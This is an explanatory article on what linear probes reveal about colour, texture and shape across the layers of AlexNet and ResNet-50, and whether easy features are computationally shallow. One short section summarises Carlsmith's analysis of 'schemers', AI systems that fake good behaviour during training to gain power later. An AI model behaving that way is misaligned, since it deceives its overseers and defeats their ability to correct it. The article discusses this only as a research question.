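# Texture, colour and shape across the layers of convolutional networks: what linear probes find, and whether easy features are shallow ones

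## Background: layers, linear probes and the three features

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the weights in those layers until the last one gives the right label for most of the training images. It is hard to tell directly what information the layers in between hold, so researchers often use linear probes. They freeze the network, take the activations (the output numbers) of one layer, and train a linear classifier to predict some property of the image from them.

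The three features are the colour, texture and shape of the object in the picture. A feature here is a property of the input, not a unit of the network. Networks learn some features more readily than others, and one possible explanation is that the easy ones take less computation and so need only a few layers. A feature's computational depth is the number of successive nonlinear layers a network needs before a linear classifier can read the feature off. Whether the easy features are the shallow ones is unsettled, partly because "layer" and "shape" are hard to define.

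### The layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50

Researchers in this area often use two networks, AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), usually in versions trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

Most of the work in both networks happens in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For a kernel K and an image I, the output at position (i, j) is

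S(i, j) = Σ K(m, n) · I(i + m, j + n),

where the sum runs over the cells (m, n) of the kernel. The grid of outputs from one kernel is a feature map, or channel. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a kernel that responds to vertical edges finds them wherever they stand in the picture. The network then applies a nonlinear function, in these two cases the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without that step two successive convolutions would amount to a single linear operation, and stacking layers would gain nothing.

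A pooling layer shrinks each feature map. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean. In a fully connected layer, every output unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, wherever in the image they came from.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, three of them followed by max pooling, and then three fully connected layers. Probing studies mostly look at three points near the end of the network, which Hermann and Lampinen define in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). "pool3" is the output of the third max-pooling layer, which follows the fifth and final convolutional layer. "fc6" and "fc7" are the outputs of the first two fully connected layers after ReLU. The third fully connected layer produces the class scores.

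ResNet-50 is built from blocks of layers with residual connections, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable. A residual connection carries a block's input past its convolutions and adds it to their result. For an input x, the block outputs x + r(x), where r is the function the convolutions compute. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks, each with three convolutions, whose kernels are 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1. These 48 convolutions, another at the start and a fully connected layer at the end make up the network's fifty layers with weights.

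The last block outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. Studies call this point "pre-pool". The network then averages each channel over the whole grid. This leaves 2,048 numbers at the point called "post-pool" and discards most of the information about where things were in the image.

Residual connections make computational steps hard to count. Since each block adds to its input rather than replacing it, something computed in the third block can reach the fifteenth without much further processing. A feature that a probe finds at layer 45 of ResNet-50 may therefore have taken fewer than 45 steps to compute.

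A second complication, which also applies to AlexNet, is that later layers take in more of the image as well as computing more. The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect it. After one 3 × 3 convolution the receptive field is three pixels wide, after two it is five, and pooling speeds up the growth. In AlexNet it grows from 11 pixels across in the first layer to 195 at pool3, in an image 224 pixels wide. A late layer might therefore do better on shape simply because the whole object fits into its units' receptive fields.

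BagNets separate the effect of depth from that of receptive field size by keeping the general architecture of ResNet-50 but capping the receptive field at 9, 17 or 33 pixels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported that the 9-pixel version had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. They then trained and tested both networks on a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaced each photograph's own texture. On these images, the BagNet's top-five accuracy was 10.0% and the ResNet-50's was 79.0%. Adding layers therefore helps little with shape if none of them can take in more than a few pixels at once.

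### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe under that name. For a layer with activations h, a probe is the function

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a matrix of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. Together they convert the activations into one score per class. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Training the probe changes only W and b. The network stays frozen, or at least receives no signal from the probe. Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer, which takes a reading without altering what it measures. Fitting W and b is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

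Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the same labels the network was trained on. On ResNet-50, with each channel pooled to keep the probes small, the probe's error on validation images was 99% at the raw input, 88% after the third block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. They also pointed out that probes can test whether a layer contains information about factors other than those labels. This is how probes are used to study texture, colour and shape.

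A feature's decodability at a layer is the accuracy a probe reaches for that feature there. This accuracy means little without three other facts about the experiment.

The most basic baseline is chance, the accuracy of guessing blindly among equally common classes. Chance is 14.3% with seven classes, 6.25% with 16 and 4.3% with 23. A decodability of 20% is therefore poor with seven classes but well above chance with 23.

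Probes are tested on held-out data, meaning images they did not see while being fitted. A probe that takes all 100,352 pre-pool activations as input and chooses among 16 classes has about 1.6 million weights, and one standard image set offers only some 700 images to fit them on. Such a probe could memorise its training labels and reveal nothing about the layer. Measuring accuracy on new images guards against this. Hermann and Lampinen's held-out scores are still slightly inflated, because they tried 36 combinations of probe settings and reported the best score.

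Researchers also need to compare a probe's results with those from a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the test error still fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. Random convolutions followed by ReLUs are already a useful transformation. High decodability in a trained network may therefore not result from training, so Hermann and Lampinen compare each trained network with an untrained copy. They call decodability above that baseline enhancement and decodability below it suppression.

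Even with all of this in place, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature for its own answers.

### Colour, texture and shape

Hermann and Lampinen drew each synthetic object in one of ten colours, and a few pixels would be enough to identify the colour.

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same from place to place. Fur is a clear example. A picture crammed with bottles also counts, though a single bottle does not, and they used such pictures for man-made objects that have no distinctive surface. Texture in this sense is mostly local. Hermann and Lampinen made their textures so that a patch of at most 10 × 10 pixels is enough to tell one from another.

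Definitions of shape differ. Geirhos and colleagues mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including the lines inside its outline. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, mean only the flat silhouette, regardless of what the object is. A study's measure of shape depends on the labels it gives its classifier, and may not closely match either definition.

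| Study | Images | What counts as shape | What the classifier must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | Photographs redrawn in another object's texture | The category of the redrawn object, such as "cat" | One of 16 categories |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Large letters made of small letters | The large letter | One of 23 letters |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Synthetic coloured objects | A geometric outline, such as a triangle | One of 7 outlines |
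| Islam and colleagues | Photographs redrawn in various textures | The silhouette | A mask marking the object's pixels |

Tests for shape differ in what they require. To label an unfamiliar cat as "cat", a classifier has to handle variation among cats. To identify a triangle, it has to recognise the shape even when it is rotated or moved. Drawing a mask requires locating an object's edges but not naming the object. Shape can therefore be present early in a network by one of these standards and late by another.

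The redrawn photographs in the first row come from Geirhos and colleagues. They are called cue-conflict images because their shape belongs to one category and their texture to another. The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four networks they were testing classified correctly, then combined the objects and textures by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints the content of one image with the textures of another. This produced five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings, or 1,280 in total. Later studies leave out the 80 in which shape and texture agree and use the other 1,200. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant, which a standard ResNet-50 labels an Indian elephant.

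Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this set for probing, with chance accuracy at 6.25% for either feature. They acknowledge several defects in it. Style transfer relies on the features of a network trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the models under test. People told to classify the images by texture were right only 14.2% of the time. Nobody knows how accurately either label could be recovered from these images even in principle, so it is risky to attribute a gap between shape and texture accuracy to the network alone.

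Navon letters avoid that problem. Each is a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The psychologist David Navon devised them in the 1970s to study whether people see the whole before the parts. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. Both come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, so neither task has an advantage in the number or kind of its classes. Hermann and colleagues rendered every pairing of two different letters at five positions, which makes 3,250 images, and rotated each by up to 45 degrees either way. Hermann and Lampinen later rotated the large and small letters independently and held out three letters, which leaves the 23 classes in the table. The drawback of Navon letters is that they look nothing like photographs.

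Cue-conflict images also provide the usual measure of a network's preference, called shape bias. This is the number of images the network classifies by shape, divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9% in people, 42.9% in AlexNet and 22.1% in ResNet-50. The ratio leaves out images on which the network gives a third answer, which can be a large share of the total. One ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias of 19.5% is calculated from only three images in five. Shape bias also varies with the details of training. Geirhos and colleagues later published 25.3% for another implementation of AlexNet, compared with their original 42.9%. Above all, shape bias describes the network's final answer, and earlier layers may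 hold a good deal of shape information that the answer does not reflect.

### Why depth matters outside vision

The difference between easy and shallow also bears on an argument about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce a schemer, an AI system that fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. One argument against this is that a schemer has to reason its way from a distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training now, which uses steps that another system could spend on the task. In Carlsmith's toy calculation, the extra reasoning takes ten of just under 10,000 serial steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. He calls the estimate hazy and is unsure whether so small a difference would affect training. One version of the argument assumes that training favours computations with few sequential steps for their own sake.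 Researchers can test that assumption with image features by giving a network a shallow feature and a deeper one and seeing which it learns.

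## What linear decodability says about information, use and depth

Suppose a linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identifies an object's shape in 60% of new images, where guessing would give 14%. This shows, with some qualifications, that the layer contains information about shape. Other experiments are needed to tell whether the network relies on shape to label images. The result also shows that five layers are enough to work out the shape this accurately, but fewer might be enough.

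### Presence and use

The early layers of a network trivially contain information about an object's shape, because the pixels of the photograph already contain everything the network could extract about it. A linear probe tests only whether weighted sums of a layer's activations separate the classes. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of probing methods, failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

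A linear probe's success does not show that the network uses the feature it decodes. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, could decode an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, which had not been trained on any task that could use colour. In a trained network, too, the later layers may give no weight to the activations that encode the feature.

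To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's output changes. They do this for texture and shape with cue-conflict images. Hermann and Lampinen did it for networks trained on binary vectors by making one of two features uninformative at test time. Another method deletes the direction that a probe relies on from the activations, then checks whether the network gets worse at its task. A feature can lie along several directions at once and survive the loss of one, so the result is easy to misread. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity.

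### Why decodability can rise when information cannot

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so it cannot add information about the image. The data processing inequality expresses this formally. If Y is the true label, X the image, and H₁ and H₂ the activations of two successive layers, then

I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Alain and Bengio give the example of a network that has to report whether a picture contains a lion. The answer is worth at most one bit, and the pixels already hold it.

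Yet their probes on ResNet-50 made far fewer errors in late layers than in early ones. The two facts are compatible because mutual information measures what a decoder with unlimited computing power could extract, while a linear probe can only take weighted sums. An encrypted message is an extreme case, since it contains the whole original message but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to introduce V-information, which measures what a restricted class of decoders can extract and which computation can increase.

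The smallest worked example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the inputs are two neighbouring pixels, each black or white, XOR detects an edge between them regardless of which side is dark. Hermann and Lampinen use XOR as their difficult feature, because they define difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract the feature, and XOR needs more than one layer. Suppose the four possible inputs are equally common:

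| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | OR | AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear threshold outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. To get all four rows right, it would need

- b ≤ 0
- w₂ + b > 0
- w₁ + b > 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two strict inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both hold, so the threshold gets at most three rows right. OR gets three right, failing only when both inputs are 1.

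Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, does worse still. It minimises a smooth loss on the predicted probability p, not the number of errors. With w₁, w₂ and b all at zero, p is ½ for every row. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is the average of (p − y)x₁, where y is the correct answer. Only the two rows with x₁ = 1 contribute, one with −½ and the other with +½, so the slope is zero. The slopes for w₂ and b cancel in the same way. Because the loss is convex, no other weights can give a lower loss, so the probe ends up at 50% accuracy, which is chance.

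The reason is that the average input is (½, ½) both when XOR is 0 and when it is 1. More generally, if the classes are equally common and have the same average activations, a linear probe fitted this way finds nothing, however much the classes differ in other respects.

Adding a hidden layer with two units raises the linear decodability of XOR from 50% to 100%, even though the layer loses information. One unit computes OR by switching on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds ½, and the other computes AND by switching on when the sum exceeds 1½. Since XOR equals OR minus AND, a probe on these two units gets every row right. But (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce identical activations, so the hidden layer doesn't record which pixel was the white one, and it carries 1.5 bits where the inputs carried two.

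Hermann and Lampinen point out that one unit for (0, 1) and another for (1, 0) would work as well as OR and AND units. They add that a very large hidden layer is likely to contain units that partly represent both solutions. This helps explain why untrained layers are useful. In the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, the first ReLU brought the largest improvement.

The example also shows that probes give only an upper bound on the computational depth a feature needs. If a probe succeeds at the third layer, three layers are enough for that feature on those images. Two layers might still be enough even if a probe fails at the second, because ordinary training doesn't require that layer to make the feature linearly decodable. Alain and Bengio observe that the training loss directly encourages linear separability only at the last layer, and that any separability in earlier layers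 is a by-product.

### How much of its input a layer keeps

Networks trained on photographs also lose information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) estimated how much in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a study of nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they passed small patches of the layer's input through the layer and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the output. They scored the reconstruction by R², the share of the variation in held-out patches that the decoder recovers. In layers with kernels larger than 1 × 1, R² fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50.

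Depth was often a poor predictor of these losses. Across all the layers of ResNet-50, R² did not correlate significantly with depth. It depended much more on effective compression, which compares the number of directions in which the input patches vary with the number of channels available to represent them. Four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer with 0.85 had an effective compression of 3.5, while the others had 6.8 to 7.6. A feature that fades in late layers may therefore have been lost at a layer with too few channels for the variation in its input, and such a layer can be at any depth.

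Training also made AlexNet keep less information. Averaged over its five convolutional layers, R² was 0.103 lower with trained weights than with random ones. This fits the probing results of Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training AlexNet to report one feature generally made that feature easier to decode and the others harder.

Each of these R² scores concerns a single layer's input, so it does not measure how much of the original photograph survives to that point. R² also differs from information in the strict sense because it gives more weight to the directions in which patches vary most. In simulations where Spiridonov and colleagues could calculate the information exactly, the trained filters in two layers carried fewer bits than random filters but allowed a better reconstruction when there was little noise.

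### Receptive fields in AlexNet

Receptive field sizes suggest a rough order in which features should become decodable. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field after L layers as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁,

where the sum runs over the layers l from 1 to L. Here kₗ is the kernel width of layer l, and the stride s of a layer is the number of positions its kernel moves at each step. Strides multiply, so a small kernel late in the network covers a lot of the image. The version of AlexNet in torchvision, a widely used software library, supplied the convolutional layers for the experiments of Hermann and Lampinen. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* lists its kernel widths and strides, from which the receptive fields follow:

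| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Pixels added | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 10 × 1 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 4 × 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 | 163 |
| pool3 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 16 | 195 |

For the synthetic objects of Hermann and Lampinen, these figures suggest that colour should become linearly decodable first, since a few pixels are enough and a weighted sum of their red, green and blue values is nearly enough to identify it. Texture should come next. The textures can be told apart within 10 × 10 pixels, which fits the receptive field of a conv1 unit, but the unit has to recognise a pattern rather than a level of brightness. Shape should come last, because each shape fills a square 128 pixels wide and conv4 is the first layer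 with a receptive field that large.

The order is more certain than the exact layer. At conv4, neighbouring units' fields are centred 16 pixels apart and are only three pixels wider than an upright shape, so the shape falls entirely within some unit's field in about one position out of sixteen. At conv5, an upright shape fits within some unit's field in every position. Hermann and Lampinen also rotated the square by up to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees it is 181 pixels across, and only pool3 has fields wide enough to contain it.

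Pixels near the centre of a receptive field also affect a unit's output more than those at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that their influence follows a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. That would make shape decodable later in the network. But a unit may not need to see the whole shape, because a single corner can distinguish a triangle from a square.

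### What the probe takes in

The prediction has a gap. It treats the probe as though it could see no further than a single unit, which is often false.

To probe a convolutional layer, researchers can flatten its feature maps into one long list of activations from every channel and position. This list has 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 entries for AlexNet's pool3 and 64 × 55 × 55 = 193,600 for conv1. The probe has a separate weight for each entry, so it covers the whole image at every layer, even conv1, where each unit covers a patch only 11 pixels wide. If all the triangles and squares stood upright in the same place, a linear classifier could distinguish them using the raw pixels, without any network layers, by checking a few spots that lie inside the square but outside the triangle.

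Randomizing position and rotation removes this shortcut. A pixel that lies inside the triangle in one image can lie outside it in the next. Averaged over many positions, all the shapes look much the same, apart from differences in area. This is close to the XOR case, where the class averages were identical and logistic regression therefore could not tell the classes apart.

A convolution followed by a ReLU can make the averages differ again. Suppose some conv1 channels respond to edges at particular angles. A triangle and a square have different mixtures of edge angles, and rotation by up to 45 degrees reduces this difference without removing it. A probe that adds up each channel's responses over all positions could therefore identify some shapes at conv1, even though no unit there covers a whole shape.

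The alternative to flattening is to pool each channel over all positions before fitting the probe. The probe then receives the average strength of each local pattern but not its location. Receptive field size now matters, because the probe cannot decode the relative position of two corners unless some unit's receptive field covers both. The order predicted from AlexNet's receptive fields therefore suits pooled probes much better than flattened ones.

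Pooling also has advantages, because it cancels out random position and leaves the probe with far fewer weights to learn. Alain and Bengio pooled the channels of ResNet-50 to reduce the number of weights. In Inception v3, another ImageNet network, they used a fixed random subset of the activations in the first few layers, which have several million. Their results for the two networks therefore come from probes built in different ways.

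How much information pooling destroys depends on where in the network it happens. In an untrained ResNet-50, Hermann and Lampinen identified the letters in Navon images with about 25% accuracy before the final pooling step, and only slightly less after it. According to Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field at that stage is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Each unit can already respond to the whole letter, so averaging over positions need not destroy much information.

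The width of a layer also matters. AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 normally have 4,096 units each, but Hermann and Lampinen cut them to 29 for the synthetic objects and 95 for the Navon letters, in proportion to the smaller number of classes. Decodability fell through these layers even before training. Going from 9,216 activations to 29 could cause such a fall at any depth, and they left the effect of width to later work.

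### Probe capacity and controls

The basic training set for the synthetic objects had 3,430 images, fewer than the 9,216 activations at pool3 and far fewer than the 193,600 at conv1, so a linear probe can usually memorise the labels. Testing on held-out images keeps memorisation from counting as success. But a probe on a very large early layer may overfit and miss a feature it could have found with more training images, which would make the feature look deep only because early layers are big.

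Accuracy also depends on which images are held out. For each task, Hermann and Lampinen held out three values of every non-target feature. A colour classifier might be trained on images without circles, squares or triangles, then tested on the colours of those shapes. This is harder than classifying new drawings of familiar combinations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

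On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which gives a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because the random tags take more examples to learn than the real ones.

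The choice of measure reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both tasks. If a study of images finds shape one percentage point more decodable in one layer than in the next, the gap could have a similar cause.

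Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, since the layer may hold information that the control task requires. Its own method was the least selective of three, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. An equivalent control for synthetic objects could give each combination of colour, texture and shape a random label, then test the probe on new drawings of the same combinations. Hermann and Lampinen instead compared their probes with chance and with an untrained network. The untrained network shows what the architecture supplies before learning, but it does not separate the layer's contribution from the probe's.

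In some settings, memorisation clearly does not explain the probes' accuracy. The networks in *Refit the Probe* tracked parity, which extends XOR to a whole sequence and is true when the number of 1s is odd. Probes scored almost 100% on the real labels, while control probes on shuffled labels averaged within 0.2 points of 50%.

The recoverability results also depend on how powerful the decoder is. Spiridonov and colleagues added hidden layers of increasing width to their linear decoder. They had decided beforehand that recoverability should stop improving with decoder width in at least 80% of the layers tested, but it did so in only 63%. Their R² values are therefore lower bounds in layers that compress their input. But the sign of the difference between trained and random weights was the same with the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases. For texture and shape, this is a reason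 to trust the change between a trained network and its untrained copy more than any single accuracy.

Accuracy also stops being informative near 100%. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes on a language model had a median accuracy of 65.3% before training and 99.8% at the first checkpoint after training began. Most concepts were then so close to 100% that accuracy could no longer be used to rank layers. Colour in AlexNet has the same problem, since a probe reads it perfectly before training and its accuracy therefore cannot show any enhancement.

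### When photographs make a feature look shallow

The images used to test a probe can change the depth at which a feature seems to appear. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment on 25 vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and let each patch's activations draw on those of the others. The researchers used photographs to train linear probes at every layer to decide whether a patch belonged to the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground). They then tested the probes, without retraining, on images that lacked particular cues. In one set, random textures or colours filled the object and the background. Another set showed random shapes placed so that a preference for the centre of the image would not help.

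On photographs, probe accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle of the network. Even probes on early layers gave useful predictions there, but they performed at about chance on the controlled images. The researchers conclude that these early-layer probes had picked up properties that accompany objects in photographs but don't define what an object is. They had ruled out two simpler explanations for the overall results, since guessing from a patch's position and probing networks with random weights both did much worse than probing trained networks.

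A probe that succeeds in early layers on photographs may therefore be decoding a correlate of shape. Success in later layers on controlled images may be closer to the feature the researcher had in mind, although it could also mean that those images are harder. The paper likewise suggests that the information could level off in early layers for photographs and in later layers for the synthetic images.

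A probe's failure to transfer does not show that the layer lacks the cue either. New probes trained directly on the controlled images decoded convexity, symmetry and parallel outlines much better than the photograph-trained probes had. The networks represented these properties, but in directions that the original probes did not use.

Vision transformers also avoid one difficulty with AlexNet, the small receptive fields of its early convolutional layers. A patch in a transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer, so small receptive fields cannot explain why figure-ground information peaks in the middle layers.

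## Linear probes on networks trained on photographs

Hermann and colleagues trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then probed them with cue-conflict images, which show an object of one category in the texture of another. Their probes decoded shape more accurately than texture in AlexNet's convolutional layers, but the reverse was true in the last block of ResNet-50. Both networks still labelled the images by texture more often than by shape.

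### Shape and texture in AlexNet and ResNet-50

For each layer, Hermann and colleagues fitted one linear probe to predict the shape category and another to predict the texture category. They first looked for a learning rate that worked, then tried several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. They fitted every probe on five different splits of the 1,200 images, recorded the highest accuracy it reached on the held-out images at any point in training, and averaged over the splits. Using the highest accuracy inflates the scores a little.

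In AlexNet, the probes reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture, against 6.25% by chance. The paper gives these figures for the convolutional layers in general, without naming a layer, but shape accuracy is higher than texture accuracy in every convolutional layer. Texture accuracy rises from layer to layer and continues to rise in the fully connected layers, where shape accuracy falls. In ResNet-50, the probes were applied only before and after the final pooling step. Before pooling, accuracy was 80.9% for texture and 66.2% for shape, and shape accuracy fell further after pooling.

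In AlexNet, shape is already easier to decode than texture at conv1, where each unit covers a patch 11 pixels wide, and texture is still becoming easier to decode in the fully connected layers. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if texture were the shallow feature and shape the deep one.

Extra layers did not make shape easier to decode in ResNet-50 either. The shape probe was almost 12 points less accurate at ResNet-50's last block, after 49 convolutions, than at AlexNet's pool3, after five. Overfitting may explain some of the gap, because the ResNet-50 layer has about eleven times as many activations. But overfitting should hurt the texture probe too, and that probe was 15 points more accurate on ResNet-50 than on AlexNet.

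Part of shape's lead over texture in AlexNet may come from how the researchers split the images. They held out one source picture of each kind, which left only two pictures for learning a texture but nine for learning a shape.

The held-out sets also seem to have been easier for the shape probe than for the texture probe. They averaged 483 images, close to the 480 expected if the researchers set aside every image with either a held-out object or a held-out texture, which is a fraction of 1 − (9/10 × 2/3) = 0.4. If so, about three-quarters of the held-out images show an object that the shape probe was trained on in other textures, while only about one in six uses a texture picture that the texture probe was trained on.

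Style transfer leaves the object where it was in the original picture, so a probe on flattened activations could recognise a familiar object at conv1 by the position of its outline. Hermann and colleagues also trained a BagNet on these images. It could not use this shortcut, because its receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and it ignores how patches are arranged, and it learned texture better than shape. The splits cannot explain everything, though, because texture came out ahead of shape in ResNet-50 on the same splits.

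Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers of both networks remove shape information. In AlexNet, the smaller size of these layers is not enough to explain the drop in shape decodability, because texture becomes more decodable in the first fully connected layer, which has fewer than half as many activations as pool3. In ResNet-50, the drop comes at the final pooling step, which has no trainable weights but discards positions, which matter more for shape than for texture.

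### What the same networks answer

To see which feature the networks used, Hermann and colleagues recorded the networks' own classifications of the cue-conflict images, adding up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each of the 16 categories.

| Network | Feature | Probe accuracy | Network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Shape | 77.9% | 19.3% |
| AlexNet | Texture | 65.6% | 32.1% |
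| ResNet-50, before pooling | Shape | 66.2% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | Texture | 80.9% | 44.9% |

The probes had an advantage over the networks on both features, because they learned from cue-conflict images, whereas the networks learned from ordinary photographs and had to choose among 1,000 classes. AlexNet's answers match the texture category, too, far less often than the texture probe's do. The 59-point gap for shape in AlexNet therefore doesn't measure how much shape information the network ignores. The change of order is more informative, because it shows that shape is more decodable than texture in AlexNet even though texture more often determines the network's answer.

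The fully connected layers may discard shape, but another experiment by Hermann and colleagues suggests that this is not the main reason. They took a separately trained AlexNet, skipped its fully connected layers and fitted a linear classifier directly to pool3, using ImageNet photographs and their usual labels. This classifier assigned cue-conflict images to the shape category 18.2% of the time and the texture category 36.5%. With the three fully connected layers in place, the figures were 17.5% and 41.2%. A linear readout of a late convolutional layer can therefore favour texture or shape, depending on the images and labels used to fit it.

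The researchers also classified each image by its five nearest neighbours in activation space, excluding neighbours made from the same object or texture picture. At AlexNet's pool3, 10.2% of images matched their neighbours in shape only, 12.6% in texture only, and 75.8% in neither. Near the end of a ResNet-50, 4.3% matched in shape only and 60.5% in texture only.

For shape, these figures are much lower than the probes' because distance counts all activations equally, while a probe can rely on the few directions that separate the shapes. The stricter rule about shared source pictures probably also lowers them. In ResNet-50, texture largely determines which images lie close together, but a linear probe can still recover shape in two images out of three.

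The networks that Hermann and colleagues probed were somewhat less biased towards texture than standard ones. ImageNet training usually uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which can cut off most of an object's outline. The probed networks were trained on central crops instead. An AlexNet trained on random crops classified 41.8% of the cue-conflict images by texture and 16.4% by shape, compared with 32.1% and 19.3% for the probed AlexNet.

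Larger changes to the training images reversed the bias towards texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified images by texture about four times as often as by shape. After longer training on photographs with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping, the same architecture classified 38.3% of images by shape and 23.3% by texture, and its accuracy on ImageNet was about five points lower. Both networks had the same number of layers, so computational depth alone cannot explain the standard network's bias towards texture.

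### Doubts about the cue-conflict images

Hermann and colleagues acknowledged that people could seldom name the textures in these images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that one cue obscures the other in some of the images. For example, a keyboard given the texture of elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard.

Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to classify such images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Yet a probe on ResNet-50 recovered the texture label in 80.9% of held-out images. The probe was presumably decoding statistics that the texture pictures share but people cannot easily name.

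They also tested whether the two labels correspond to separate features. For a large set of networks, they compared accuracy on each category of cue-conflict images with accuracy on silhouettes and on edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape labels correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture labels also correlated with accuracy on the shape stimuli, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

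This makes it less surprising that shape can be decoded early in AlexNet. If the shape label depends mostly on edges, conv1 already contains much of the information a probe can use. It also means that texture may become easier to decode through the network partly because small contours do, such as the outlines of individual clocks in a texture made of clocks.

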